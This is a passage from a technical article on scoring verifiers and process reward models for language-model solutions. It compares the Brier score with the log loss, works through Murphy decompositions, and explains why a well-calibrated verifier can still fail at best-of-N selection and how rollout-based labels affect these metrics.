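| 10⁻⁷ | 16.1 | 0.6422 | 5 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 34.5 | 0.6606 | 2 |

The last column shows how many of the incorrect solutions scored 0.9 would have to score 1 instead for the log loss to exceed 0.6899. At the smallest clipping distance, two in a thousand are enough. The log loss of a verifier that gives scores of 0 or 1 therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports the clipping distance. *RCProb* (2026), which extracts probabilistic rules from ensembles of decision trees, reports the Brier score alongside the log loss partly because clipping does not affect the Brier score.

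Many verifiers give a score of exactly 1 only because of rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid function returns 1 once its input z reaches about 17. An evaluator who keeps z can calculate the penalty for an incorrect solution as ln(1 + e^z). This is close to z when z is large, so the penalty stays finite without clipping.

Recalibration can also create zeros and ones, because a small bin may contain only incorrect or only correct solutions. Oberman, Finlay and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Top-1 Uncertainty estimates for classification by score based models*, add one imaginary case to each bin, with a value equal to the model's overall accuracy. If that accuracy is 0.46, a bin of nine solutions, all correct, would get (9 + 0.46)/10 = 0.946 instead of 1.

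The log loss penalizes confident errors heavily, which is useful if they are the main danger, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends it for that case. But some apparent verifier errors are mistakes by the checker. Suppose a verifier gives every correct solution a score of 0.9999, and the checker wrongly rejects 1% of them. Those rejections add 0.092 to the average log loss on these solutions but only 0.01 to the Brier score.

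### Opposite rankings caused by reliability

The log loss and the Brier score can disagree even when no verifier score is exactly 0 or 1. For example, two verifiers might sort 200 solutions into the same two groups of 100, with 90 correct solutions in the first group and 10 in the second. The bold verifier gives the groups scores of 0.999 and 0.001, while the cautious verifier gives them 0.7 and 0.3.

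| | Brier reliability | Brier score | Log-loss reliability | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.0098 | 0.0998 | 0.3666 | 0.6917 |
| Cautious | 0.0400 | 0.1300 | 0.1163 | 0.4414 |

The bold verifier has a better Brier score than the cautious one but a worse log loss. The disagreement comes entirely from reliability, because both verifiers produce the same groups and so have the same resolution and uncertainty under each metric. After recalibration, both would give the same scores, 0.9 and 0.1.

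One way to choose between the rankings is to consider how people will use the scores. Suppose a user accepts a solution if its score is above a threshold c, and sets c higher when accepting a wrong solution would do more harm. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) shows that the Brier score averages the harm from bad decisions evenly over all thresholds, while the log loss weights each threshold by 1/(c(1 − c)). This weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.99.

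In the better group, where 90% of solutions are correct, a user who relies on the cautious verifier rejects solutions worth accepting if their threshold is between 0.7 and 0.9. A user who relies on the bold verifier accepts solutions that are not safe enough if their threshold is between 0.9 and 0.999. The cautious verifier's range of wrong decisions is about twice as wide, but the log loss gives much more weight to thresholds near 1. The log loss ranking is more relevant here for someone who will act only on scores above 0.99, while the Brier score ranking is more relevant for thresholds around 0.8.

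Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, point out that scoring rules can disagree about imperfect forecasters even with unlimited data. They conclude that the rule has to suit the application.

### Better-informed verifiers and resolution

The Brier score and log loss can still disagree about two perfectly calibrated verifiers, because they also measure resolution differently. But they must agree when one verifier is better informed in the specific sense that Bröcker, following DeGroot and Fienberg, calls sufficiency.

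Verifier 1 is sufficient for verifier 2 if someone who sees only verifier 1's scores could imitate verifier 2. For each score from verifier 1, they would draw a random score from those that verifier 2 tends to give in such cases. If the drawn scores have the same statistical relationship to the outcomes as verifier 2's real scores, then verifier 2 provides no information about the outcomes beyond what verifier 1 provides. In the simplest case, verifier 2 only rounds or merges verifier 1's scores.

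Bröcker proved that in this situation verifier 2 cannot have higher resolution under any strictly proper score. For example, merging the 0.9 and 0.6 groups of the 1,000 solutions creates a group of 700, of which 430 are correct. Brier resolution falls from 0.0624 to 0.0555, and mutual information from 0.1401 to 0.1257 nats.

The result covers resolution but not the total score. A better-informed verifier can still get a worse grade if its reliability error is large enough. Bröcker also thought it plausible that the ranking would depend on the scoring rule when neither verifier is sufficient for the other. Two perfectly calibrated verifiers can show that it does. Each scores 100 solutions, 50 of them correct:

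- The steady verifier gives 0.8 to 50 solutions, of which 40 are correct, and 0.2 to the other 50, of which 10 are correct.
- The selective verifier gives 1 to 15 correct solutions, 0 to 15 incorrect ones, and 0.5 to the other 70.

| | Brier resolution | Brier score | Mutual information | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.090 | 0.160 | 0.193 | 0.500 |
| Selective | 0.075 | 0.175 | 0.208 | 0.485 |

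The steady verifier, which has some information about every solution, gets the better Brier score, but the selective verifier, which is certain and correct on 30 cases and has no information about the rest, gets the better log loss.

Delong and Wüthrich show that calibrated predictors have the same ranking under every loss function of this kind exactly when their Lorenz curves don't cross. A Lorenz curve shows what share of the total score belongs to the lowest-scoring 10% of solutions, the lowest 20% and so on. The lowest 15% have 6% of the steady verifier's total score and none of the selective verifier's, but the lowest half have 20% of the steady verifier's and 35% of the selective verifier's, so the curves cross. According to Delong and Wüthrich, curves that don't cross are very rare in practice, so the log loss and the Brier score can't be assumed to agree.

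Oberman and colleagues found a milder case when they compared ways of predicting whether an image classifier was right. Calibration errors were small for all the methods. The classifier's own top probability had a better Brier score (0.034) than a method based on dropout (0.038), which measures how much the output varies when parts of the network are randomly switched off. Both had a log loss of 0.13 to two decimals. The dropout method was better at picking out nearly certain cases. In the half of cases where it was most confident, its average predicted accuracy was 99.8%, compared with 98.9% for the other method.

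### What a falling training loss means

Developers train many verifiers on the log loss, which *What should an AI assessor optimise for?* (2025) describes as a common choice for neural classifiers in general. Suppose the validation loss of the 1,000-solution verifier falls from 0.628 to 0.550. Reliability may have fallen from 0.079 to zero while the scores still sort the solutions into the same groups, or resolution may have risen from 0.140 to 0.219 while reliability stayed the same. Only the second change makes the scores more informative about which solutions are correct, but the loss curve looks the same in both cases.

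The terms can move in opposite directions. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, tracked both parts of the validation loss while training an image classifier and found that the two reached their minimums at different times. In the typical case they describe, a network that already separates its training examples well has to make very confident predictions to stay calibrated on them. It then becomes overconfident on new examples, although it may still be getting better at telling the classes apart. The total loss can rise during this phase, and a developer who keeps the version with the lowest total loss gets one that minimizes neither part.

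Berta and colleagues instead rescale the probabilities with a single fitted number after every pass through the training data, and keep the version of the model with the lowest loss after rescaling. This gave lower final losses on image datasets and most of the larger tabular datasets, but the results were less clear on small or easy ones. They also suggest the Brier score as a simpler stopping criterion, because it is less sensitive to sharp swings in calibration. The experiments did not include verifiers, so the size of the effect on them is unknown.

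The choice of score also matters when developers reward a language model for both answering correctly and stating its confidence honestly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) shows that the log loss can then favor worse answers. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states p honestly, the expected reward is p² with the Brier penalty and p minus the entropy of p with the log-loss penalty. An answer with an even chance of being right earns 0.25 under the Brier version but −0.19 under the log version. An answer that is certain to be wrong, with a stated confidence of zero, earns 0 under both, so the log version rewards it more than the answer with an even chance.

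## Why can a well-calibrated verifier fail to pick the right solution?

Best-of-N compares solutions to the same problem, while reliability, resolution and AUROC are usually calculated over the solutions to all problems together. A well-calibrated verifier with resolution close to zero is little or no help in choosing between two attempts at one problem. A verifier can also do well on all three measures and still be no help, if its resolution comes entirely from telling easy problems from hard ones.

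### Good calibration with little resolution

A verifier that assigns every solution a score equal to the base rate is perfectly calibrated, but best-of-N with its scores amounts to picking at random. Real scores are rarely constant, but they can have low ECE largely because they cluster closely around the base rate.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* has an example. It tested five language models on factual questions and mathematics problems, and compared three signals of confidence: the confidence that a model stated in words, a linear probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations), and the agreement among ten sampled answers. The nearly equal ECEs and the twofold gap in resolution on its full test set came from sets of questions that differed by signal. On the 842 questions that had all three signals,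 the results were:

| Signal | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.0326 | 0.0017 | 0.0316 | 0.1713 |
| Probe | 0.0338 | 0.0022 | 0.0515 | 0.1524 |
| Agreement | 0.0680 | 0.0081 | 0.0637 | 0.1465 |

In the fairer comparison, resolution still differs by a factor of two, but the ECEs are no longer equal. Agreement now has the worst ECE and the best Brier score, so choosing by ECE would leave a developer with the least informative signal. Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the base rate of 0.28. In nine of the ten combinations of model and dataset, it never exceeded 0.50 after calibration.

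Each question appears only once in this comparison, so the differences in resolution reflect how well the signals separate different questions, not whether any signal could choose between two answers to the same question.

### Verifiers A and B

Suppose a generator has a pass rate of 0.9 on half of the problems and 0.1 on the other half, and we sample the same number of solutions to each problem. The base rate is 0.5 and uncertainty is 0.25. Two verifiers score the solutions:

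- Verifier A gives every solution the pass rate of its problem, 0.9 or 0.1.
- Verifier B flags 80% of correct solutions and 20% of incorrect ones, whatever the problem. It gives flagged solutions 0.8 and all others 0.2.

A and B are both perfectly calibrated over the whole set. A is calibrated by construction. For B, correct flagged solutions make up 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% of the set and incorrect flagged ones 0.5 × 0.2 = 10%, so 80% of flagged solutions are correct. By the same calculation, 20% of unflagged solutions are correct.

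| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reliability | 0 | 0 |
| Pooled resolution | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Pooled AUROC | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Within-problem AUROC | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Best-of-N accuracy for large N | 0.50 | 0.64 |

B does no better than A on any of the pooled measures. But A gives every solution to a problem the same score, so picking the highest-scoring one means picking at random. That pick is correct on 90% of easy problems and 10% of hard ones, which averages to 50%, the same as taking a single sample.

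With B, a large pool almost always contains some flagged solutions, and best-of-N returns one of them at random. On an easy problem, 72% of solutions are correct and flagged and 2% are incorrect and flagged, so the returned solution is correct with probability 0.72/0.74 = 0.973. On a hard problem, the shares are 8% and 18%, and the probability is 0.08/0.26 = 0.308. The average of the two probabilities is 0.640.

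| Samples per problem | A | B | At least one correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.00 |

B stops improving after about 16 samples because a larger pool increases the number of flagged solutions but not the fraction of them that are correct. About three quarters of B's gain comes from the hard problems, where accuracy triples.

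In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) use an example like verifier A, with pass rates of 0.95 and 0.05. They point out that such scores do well on the standard metrics without distinguishing between answers to the same question.

### Splitting the variance of the scores

When a verifier is calibrated, each score equals the observed frequency in its group, so resolution is simply the variance of the scores. The law of total variance splits it by problem:

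resolution = variance of the problems' mean scores + average variance of the scores within a problem

For A this is 0.16 + 0. For B, the mean score is 0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2 = 0.644 on an easy problem and 0.356 on a hard one. Each mean is 0.144 away from 0.5, so the between-problem part is 0.144² = 0.021. The within-problem part is 0.74 × 0.26 × 0.6² = 0.069, and the two add up to 0.09.

A verifier cannot select among solutions to a problem if it gives them all the same score. It can also fail when its scores differ, because the differences may be unrelated to correctness. Suppose a third verifier guesses separately for each solution whether the problem is easy or hard, and is right nine times in ten regardless of whether the solution is correct. It gives 0.82 if it guesses "easy" and 0.18 if it guesses "hard", which match the observed frequencies of correct solutions. Its resolution is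 0.102, higher than B's, and 0.037 of that is variance within problems. But its within-problem AUROC is 0.50, because within each problem its scores vary independently of correctness.

### The Murphy identity for one problem at a time

To exclude such noise, we need to compare scores with outcomes inside each problem. Write rⱼ for the pass rate of problem j. Among the solutions to problem j, let wⱼₖ be the share with score pₖ and qⱼₖ the share of those that are correct. The Murphy decomposition applies to this small set as it does to any other:

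Brier score on problem j = Σₖ wⱼₖ(pₖ − qⱼₖ)² − Σₖ wⱼₖ(qⱼₖ − rⱼ)² + rⱼ(1 − rⱼ)

If every problem has the same number of solutions, averaging the left side over problems gives the ordinary Brier score. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* proves more generally that, for a table of examples and classes, averaging by row, by column or over all cells gives the same Brier score. But the three terms on the right do change.

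| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, pooled | 0 | 0.160 | 0.250 | 0.090 |
| A, averaged by problem | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| B, pooled | 0 | 0.090 | 0.250 | 0.160 |
| B, averaged by problem | 0.085 | 0.015 | 0.090 | 0.160 |

Uncertainty falls by the variance of the pass rates, here 0.4² = 0.16, because knowing how hard each problem is for the generator removes that much of it. All of A's resolution came from differences in difficulty between problems, so its resolution falls to zero.

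B acquires a reliability error of 0.085. Flagged solutions all score 0.8, but 97% of them are correct on easy problems and only 31% on hard ones. B is too cautious on easy problems and too confident on hard ones, and over the whole set the errors cancel. In general, the averaged reliability equals the pooled reliability plus the variance, from one problem to another, of the observed frequency at the same score. It can never be lower than the pooled figure. (With few solutions per problem, chance also inflates the averaged terms.)

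This reliability error makes B the worse forecaster but doesn't hurt selection. Best-of-N only requires that flagged solutions be correct more often than unflagged ones, which is true on every problem.

B's within-problem resolution of 0.015 is much smaller than A's pooled 0.16, partly because even a perfect verifier could reach only 0.09 within problems. Learning the pass rates lowers the Brier score from the constant forecast's 0.25 to 0.09, and combining them with B's flags would lower it further to 0.075. The same two steps lower the log loss by 0.368 and 0.073 nats. Under either loss, a verifier trained on solutions like these improves its score far more by recognizing hard problems than by comparing solutions to the same problem.

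### Why pooled AUROC has the same blind spot

Pooled AUROC compares correct solutions with incorrect ones across the whole set, and in a large set nearly all of these pairs combine solutions to different problems. With 1,000 problems in the example above, only about one pair in 2,800 comes from a single problem. A verifier could rank all the same-problem pairs the wrong way round and its pooled AUROC would barely fall.

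Within-problem AUROC uses only pairs of solutions to the same problem, so it leaves out problems whose solutions are all correct or all incorrect. One way to combine the remaining problems is to calculate an AUROC for each and average the results. Taubenfeld and colleagues instead pool these within-problem pairs, which gives more weight to problems with pass rates near one half. As published, their formula gives no credit for ties, so it is not quite an AUROC.

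### A calibrated probe that selects about as well as a vote

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the clearest real case resembling verifier A in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. They trained a linear probe on a model's activations just before it states its final answer, using solutions to about 10,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA training set. They sampled ten answers to each of 1,000 test questions from TriviaQA and from three other sets of factual questions not used in training.

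The probe's calibration was excellent. For Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, ECE was 0.015, compared with 0.178 for the confidence the model stated in words. The Murphy terms, calculated with ten bins, also look good on TriviaQA:

| Questions | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.001 | 0.116 | 0.197 | 0.081 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.000 | 0.098 | 0.196 | 0.097 |
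| NQ-open | 0.009 | 0.077 | 0.246 | 0.177 |
| SimpleQA | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.061 | 0.076 |

On TriviaQA, stated confidence had a reliability error of 0.052 and a resolution of 0.059, so the probe was better on both measures. A probe can get a low Brier score even when it can barely tell which answers are correct. On SimpleQA, the probe's Brier score is the lowest of the four datasets, but it is still worse than the 0.061 that a constant forecast of the base rate would score. The score is low because the questions are so hard that the model answers only about 7% of them correctly.

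Xi and colleagues then used the probe to select among 32 sampled answers and compared this method with majority voting, which returns the most frequent answer.

| Questions | Pooled AUROC | Within-question AUROC | Highest probe score | Majority vote | At least one correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.948 | 0.743 | 0.778 | 0.771 | 0.879 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.913 | 0.700 | 0.315 | 0.306 | 0.447 |
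| NQ-open | 0.826 | 0.587 | 0.458 | 0.492 | 0.695 |
| SimpleQA | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.074 | 0.077 | 0.246 |

Neither the probe nor the vote is consistently better, and both often fail to pick a correct answer when one is available. Over the four sets together, the probe's within-question AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B. Scoring each answer by how often it occurred gave 0.637 and 0.669. The probe is therefore less extreme than verifier A, because it has some within-question information, especially on TriviaQA, but no more than counting answers provides.

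Selection also had limited room to help, because only 266 of the 1,000 TriviaQA questions had both correct and incorrect answers among the ten samples. On the other 734, any choice would have given the same result, so the probe's resolution there could only come from separating questions the model could answer from those it couldn't.

A further experiment shows that differences between answers to the same question contributed little to the pooled measures. Xi and colleagues fine-tuned models to state the probe's score as their confidence. In one version, they replaced each answer's score with the average for its question, which removed those differences from the training data. On the three unfamiliar sets, ECE fell from 0.113 to 0.099 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.140 to 0.089 for Ministral-3-8B, and pooled AUROC rose slightly for both models.

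This evidence is mainly about recalling facts. The one mathematical test applied the TriviaQA probe, without retraining, to Qwen3-14B's solutions to the 500 competition problems of MATH-500. The probe still ranked solutions well, with an AUROC of 0.864, but its ECE rose to 0.398 because 94% of the solutions were correct, far more than on TriviaQA. Stated confidence was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.045, but ranked solutions less well, with an AUROC of 0.638. Its Brier score of 0.052 was about what a constant forecast would get. All these figures pool solutions across problems, so they don't show whether the probe could rank solutions to the same problem.

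### Evidence from mathematics and code

Taubenfeld and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question from nine language models and took a weighted majority vote, in which answers with higher confidence counted for more. Half of their benchmarks were mathematical. The savings column shows how many fewer samples a weighted vote with ten answers needed than an ordinary vote with the same accuracy.

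| Source of confidence | ECE | Brier score | Correct answer scored higher, same question | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 0.187 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 0.173 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Probability of the whole response | 0.090 | 0.192 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability of judging the answer true | 0.030 | 0.182 | 62.3% | 46% |

The methods rank in the same order by savings as they do in the within-question column, while the method with the best ECE saved the least. This comparison covers only four methods, its figures are averages over all models and benchmarks, and the ECEs and Brier scores were measured after recalibration. Still, it is direct evidence that within-question ranking predicts how useful scores are for choosing an answer, and that calibration may not.

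*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* reports the AUROC of trained reward models on each problem, based on large pools of sampled solutions. On 83 competitive programming problems, the reward model CodeScaler-8B had a mean AUROC of 0.865 and did better than chance on 96% of the problems. On 27 problems from HMMT, a difficult mathematics competition, the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had a mean of only 0.597. It did no better than chance on 30% of the HMMT problems and had an AUROC below 0.443 on 25%, where incorrect solutions tended to score higher than correct ones. The two results come from different reward models, generators and problems, so they don't establish that code is easier to verify than mathematics.

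A verifier's average performance can hide such failures. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) calculated a reward model's AUROC separately for each group of responses that included both correct and incorrect ones. The median was 0.92, but the mean was only 0.79, and about a fifth of the groups were at or below 0.7. The model therefore ranked responses well on most problems but very poorly on some.

A verifier's errors may be concentrated on hard problems, where selection matters most. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 language models as verifiers and found that they accepted correct solutions more often on easier problems, while their rate of rejecting incorrect solutions had no consistent relationship with difficulty. It is therefore a simplification to assume that verifier B flags 80% of correct solutions at every difficulty. Suppose B flags 90% of correct solutions to easy problems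 and 60% of correct solutions to hard ones, and still flags 20% of incorrect solutions. Most correct solutions belong to easy problems, so the flagged share of all correct solutions rises to 87% and pooled AUROC rises from 0.80 to 0.835. But best-of-N accuracy for large N falls from 0.64 to 0.61, because a flagged solution to a hard problem is now correct only 25% of the time.

### Testing whether the score depends on the solution

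One way to test whether a verifier resembles A is to hide the solution from it. If its scores still predict correctness, it is getting information from the problem alone. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) ran this test on verifiers for autoformalization, the translation of problems into a formal language that a solver can process. An untrained verifier given only the problem had an AUROC of 0.751. The trained version was near chance (0.521) with the problem alone but reached 0.960 when given the translation too. It was also near chance on translations paired with the wrong problems, so its high AUROC came from comparing the translation with the problem.

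Another check is to measure how much the scores add to a forecast based on difficulty. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) did this for signals taken from a model's internal activity during reasoning, and found that they added no detectable AUROC to a difficulty baseline on new problems. The paper also reproduced an earlier positive result under closely matched conditions, but the result fell to chance in comparisons between solutions to the same problem.

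Even a signal that separates correct from incorrect answers to the same question may not work for other models. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) paired a correct answer with an incorrect one to the same question and tried to predict which was correct before the model had stated either. Predictions based on token probabilities and features of the question were right on 52% of 73 pairs, and adding the model's hidden states raised this to 69%. But in a second set of pairs, the method was right 76% of the time when the incorrect answer came earlier in the model's output than the correct one, and 52% of the time otherwise. Much of the signal may therefore have reflected how soon the model would commit to an answer. That can help select answers from this model, but it might not work for a model whose incorrect answers come later.

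### When between-problem resolution is what a user needs

Pooled resolution is still useful, because many users see one solution per problem and have to decide whether to trust it. For them, A is the better verifier. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, an incorrect one loses a point, and leaving a problem unanswered earns nothing. Answering every problem earns zero on average. If a user answers only when A gives a score of 0.9, they answer half of the problems with 90% accuracy and earn 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.40 points per problem. With B, they answer half of the problems with 80% accuracy and earn 0.30.

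A's score also depends only on the problem, so a verifier of this kind could help decide which problems to attempt before the generator has written anything. Xi and colleagues similarly recommend their probe as a measure of confidence instead of a way to choose answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models used as judges. Pooled agreement can be appropriate for comparing whole models over many prompts, but choosing a response to one prompt requires ranking the responses to that prompt. Difficulty can inflate the pooled figure, and so can anything else that raises or lowers the scores of all the candidates together.

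A's advantage depends on having few solutions per problem. With many, a user can also tell from B's flags which problems are easy, because B flags 74% of the solutions to an easy problem and 26% of those to a hard one. A user who submits a flagged solution to each easy problem and skips the hard ones is right 97.3% of the time and earns 0.47 points per problem. With A, the user still earns 0.40 however many solutions the generator writes.

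## What changes when the score predicts the success of an unfinished solution?

A checker can determine whether a finished solution is correct, but nobody can directly observe an unfinished solution's probability of success. Noise in sampled estimates of that probability affects the Brier score and its uncertainty term. The probability also changes as the solution grows, so the resolution a verifier can reach depends on which step it scores.

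### Labels from rollouts

To label a prefix, developers have the generator complete it N times, count the K completions that reach the correct answer, and use K/N to estimate the success probability p. Park and colleagues used 8 completions per prefix. The training data in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* by Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) include 16 completions for each of 3.2 million prefixes, or about 51 million in total.

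If the rollouts are independent, K follows a binomial distribution, and K/N has mean p and variance p(1 − p)/N. For p = 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.18 with 8 rollouts and 0.125 with 16. Two sets of 16 rollouts from the same prefix could easily have 7 and 10 successes.

Some developers turn the count into a yes-or-no label. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) distinguishes the soft label K/N from the hard label, which is 1 if at least one rollout succeeds. The chance of a hard label of 1 is 1 − (1 − p)^N, so a verifier that predicts this chance perfectly overestimates the success probability p. With 16 rollouts, its score would be 0.81 for a prefix with p = 0.1 and 0.997 for one with p = 0.3. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) treats such positive labels as noisy and models p with a Beta distribution, which covers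 values from 0 to 1. A prefix with one success in 16 rollouts gets a hard label of 1, but its expected success probability is only 2/18 = 0.11 if all values of p are equally likely beforehand.

Soft labels are unreliable when success is rare. *The Variance of Thought* (Li, 2026) shows that the number of rollouts needed to estimate a small success probability p grows roughly as 1/p. If p = 0.01, there is an 85% chance that 16 rollouts all fail and the label is 0. This error barely changes the Brier score, but the label cannot distinguish a prefix that rarely succeeds from one that never does.

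### The Brier score against K/N

Write s for the verifier's score from here on, so that p can stand for the success probability. The error against the label is

s − K/N = (s − p) − (K/N − p)

Squaring the right-hand side gives two squares and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero because K/N equals p on average, and the second square averages to the variance of K/N. So

expected squared error against K/N = (s − p)² + p(1 − p)/N

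With a single 0/1 outcome, N is 1, which gives back the identity that makes the Brier score proper:

expected squared error against one outcome = (s − p)² + p(1 − p)

In both cases, s = p gives the lowest expected error. But the error that remains, even for a perfect verifier, is very different:

| Target | Perfect verifier, p = 0.5 | Perfect verifier, p = 0.9 | Score of 0.7 when p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
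| One outcome | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.290 |
| 8 rollouts | 0.031 | 0.011 | 0.071 |
| 16 rollouts | 0.016 | 0.006 | 0.056 |

A verifier that is off by 0.2 gets a much better Brier score against the success rate over 16 rollouts than a perfect verifier gets against single outcomes. Brier scores from papers that use different targets or different numbers of rollouts are therefore not comparable.

Qiao and colleagues used 16 rollouts per prefix and report an average Brier score of 0.209 for a standard process reward model. That would be unremarkable against single outcomes, since much of it could be unavoidable. But when the target is K/16, the fraction of rollouts that succeed, rollout noise accounts for at most 0.25/16 = 0.016. The rest implies a root-mean-square gap of about 0.44 between the model's score and the success probability. For comparison, a constant score of 0.5 can never miss by more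 than 0.5.

An evaluator who keeps the counts can convert between the two targets. For any one prefix, the average squared error over the N separate rollouts equals

(s − K/N)² + (K/N)(1 − K/N)

If the score is 0.9 and 6 of 8 rollouts succeed, the squared error against K/N is 0.0225 and the second term, the variance of the eight outcomes, is 0.1875. Their sum, 0.21, is the average of six penalties of 0.01 and two of 0.81. Dividing the second term by N − 1 gives 0.027, an unbiased estimate of the variance in K/N due to rollout sampling. Subtracting this from 0.0225 gives about −0.004. A true squared gap can't be negative, but averaging these differences over many prefixes gives an unbiased estimate of the mean of (s − p)².

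The log loss does not have this problem. Its usual form for soft labels is

−(K/N) ln s − (1 − K/N) ln(1 − s)

The log loss against the fraction of N rollouts that succeed equals the average log loss over the separate rollouts, so its expected value is the same for any N. If each rollout has a 0.5 probability of success, a perfect verifier has an expected log loss of 0.693 whether there is one rollout or 16.

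### The three terms for a fractional target

Murphy's derivation also works when the target is K/N. Reliability compares each score with the mean of K/N among prefixes with that score. Resolution measures how much those means vary. Only uncertainty takes a new form, because the target is no longer just 0 or 1:

uncertainty = variance of K/N = variance of p + average of p(1 − p)/N

The first part is real variation among prefixes, and the second is rollout noise. With N = 1, they add up to b(1 − b), where b is the base rate.

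Suppose half of a set of prefixes have p = 0.9 and the other half p = 0.1, and a verifier gives them 0.8 and 0.2. Its terms, apart from chance variation, are:

| Rollouts per prefix | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.2500 | 0.1000 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.1713 | 0.0213 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.1656 | 0.0156 | 0.91 |
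| Unlimited | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.1600 | 0.0100 | 0.94 |

Reliability and resolution do not depend on the number of rollouts N, because the mean of K/N in a group estimates the same quantity for any N. The Brier score and the skill score both improve with more rollouts, even though the verifier has not changed. When papers use different values of N, readers can therefore compare reliability and resolution but not total scores, as long as the papers report the two terms separately and use the same prefixes and generator.

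The formula also limits resolution to at most the variance of p, because the verifier's score is based only on the prefix and not on how the rollout turns out. In this example the verifier reaches that limit of 0.16, even though the uncertainty term computed from single outcomes is 0.25.

### How the success probability moves

The success probability before a step is the average of the success probabilities after it, weighted by how likely the generator is to write each possible step. If a prefix has p = 0.7, some next steps raise the probability and others lower it, but the average stays at 0.7. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. Over many attempts at one problem, the average success probability at every step therefore equals the pass rate.

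The variance of p, however, grows with each step, because changes at different steps are uncorrelated and each adds its mean squared change to the variance. At the end, p is 0 or 1. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BRIAR*, a method for training reasoning models, prove that the expected squared changes over a whole solution add up to r(1 − r), where r is the pass rate. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026), which is about training robot-control models, extends this result to any intermediate point, where the expected squared changes still to come add up to p(1 − p). This remaining sum is 0.25 for a prefix with p = 0.5 and less than 0.05 for one with p = 0.95.

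For example, suppose a problem has a pass rate of 0.5 and its solutions have three steps. After step 1, half of the prefixes have p = 0.7 and half have p = 0.3. At step 2, three quarters of the 0.7 group rise to 0.9 and the rest fall to 0.1, which keeps the group's average at 0.7. The 0.3 group also keeps its average, because only a quarter of it rises to 0.9 and the rest falls to 0.1. Step 3 completes the solution.

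| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success probabilities | 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.9 or 0.1 | 1 or 0 |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Variance of p (highest possible resolution) | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Variance added by the step | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Average of p(1 − p) | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0 |

The last row is the Brier score of a perfect verifier against single outcomes. It falls from 0.21 to zero because the outcome depends less and less on chance in the remaining steps, not because the verifier improves. The log loss falls to zero for the same reason. A longer prefix contains the shorter one, so a perfect verifier of the longer prefix is sufficient, in Bröcker's sense, for a perfect verifier of the shorter one, and its resolution is at least as high under every strictly proper score.

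In real solutions, the variance may come from a few steps. Li calls the points that contribute most "critical forks". The generator's next word can be hard to predict even at points that aren't critical forks, because different wordings of the same idea leave p unchanged. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model that has already solved a problem and may or may not check its answer again. Its next words are hard to predict, but its success probability is close to 1.

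The success probability can also follow very different paths in different solutions. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimates it from 50 rollouts per step and sorts reasoning traces into six patterns. In a "gradual climb", the estimate rises over many steps, while in a "sudden climb" one step accounts for at least half of the rise. Other traces dip and recover, or reach a high probability and then fall. A step counts as high only if the lower end of a 95% confidence interval is above 0.5, which takes 32 successes out of 50. With 8 rollouts, it would take 7 successes, so data with few rollouts may show only large changes.

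### How pooling the steps hides an uninformative start

Suppose a verifier gives every prefix 0.5 after step 1 of the three-step example, but gives the exact success probability after steps 2 and 3. It is perfectly calibrated at every step. Compare it with a verifier that is exact throughout:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | All steps pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution, exact verifier | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.150 |
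| Resolution, uninformative at step 1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.137 |
| AUROC, exact verifier | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| AUROC, uninformative at step 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

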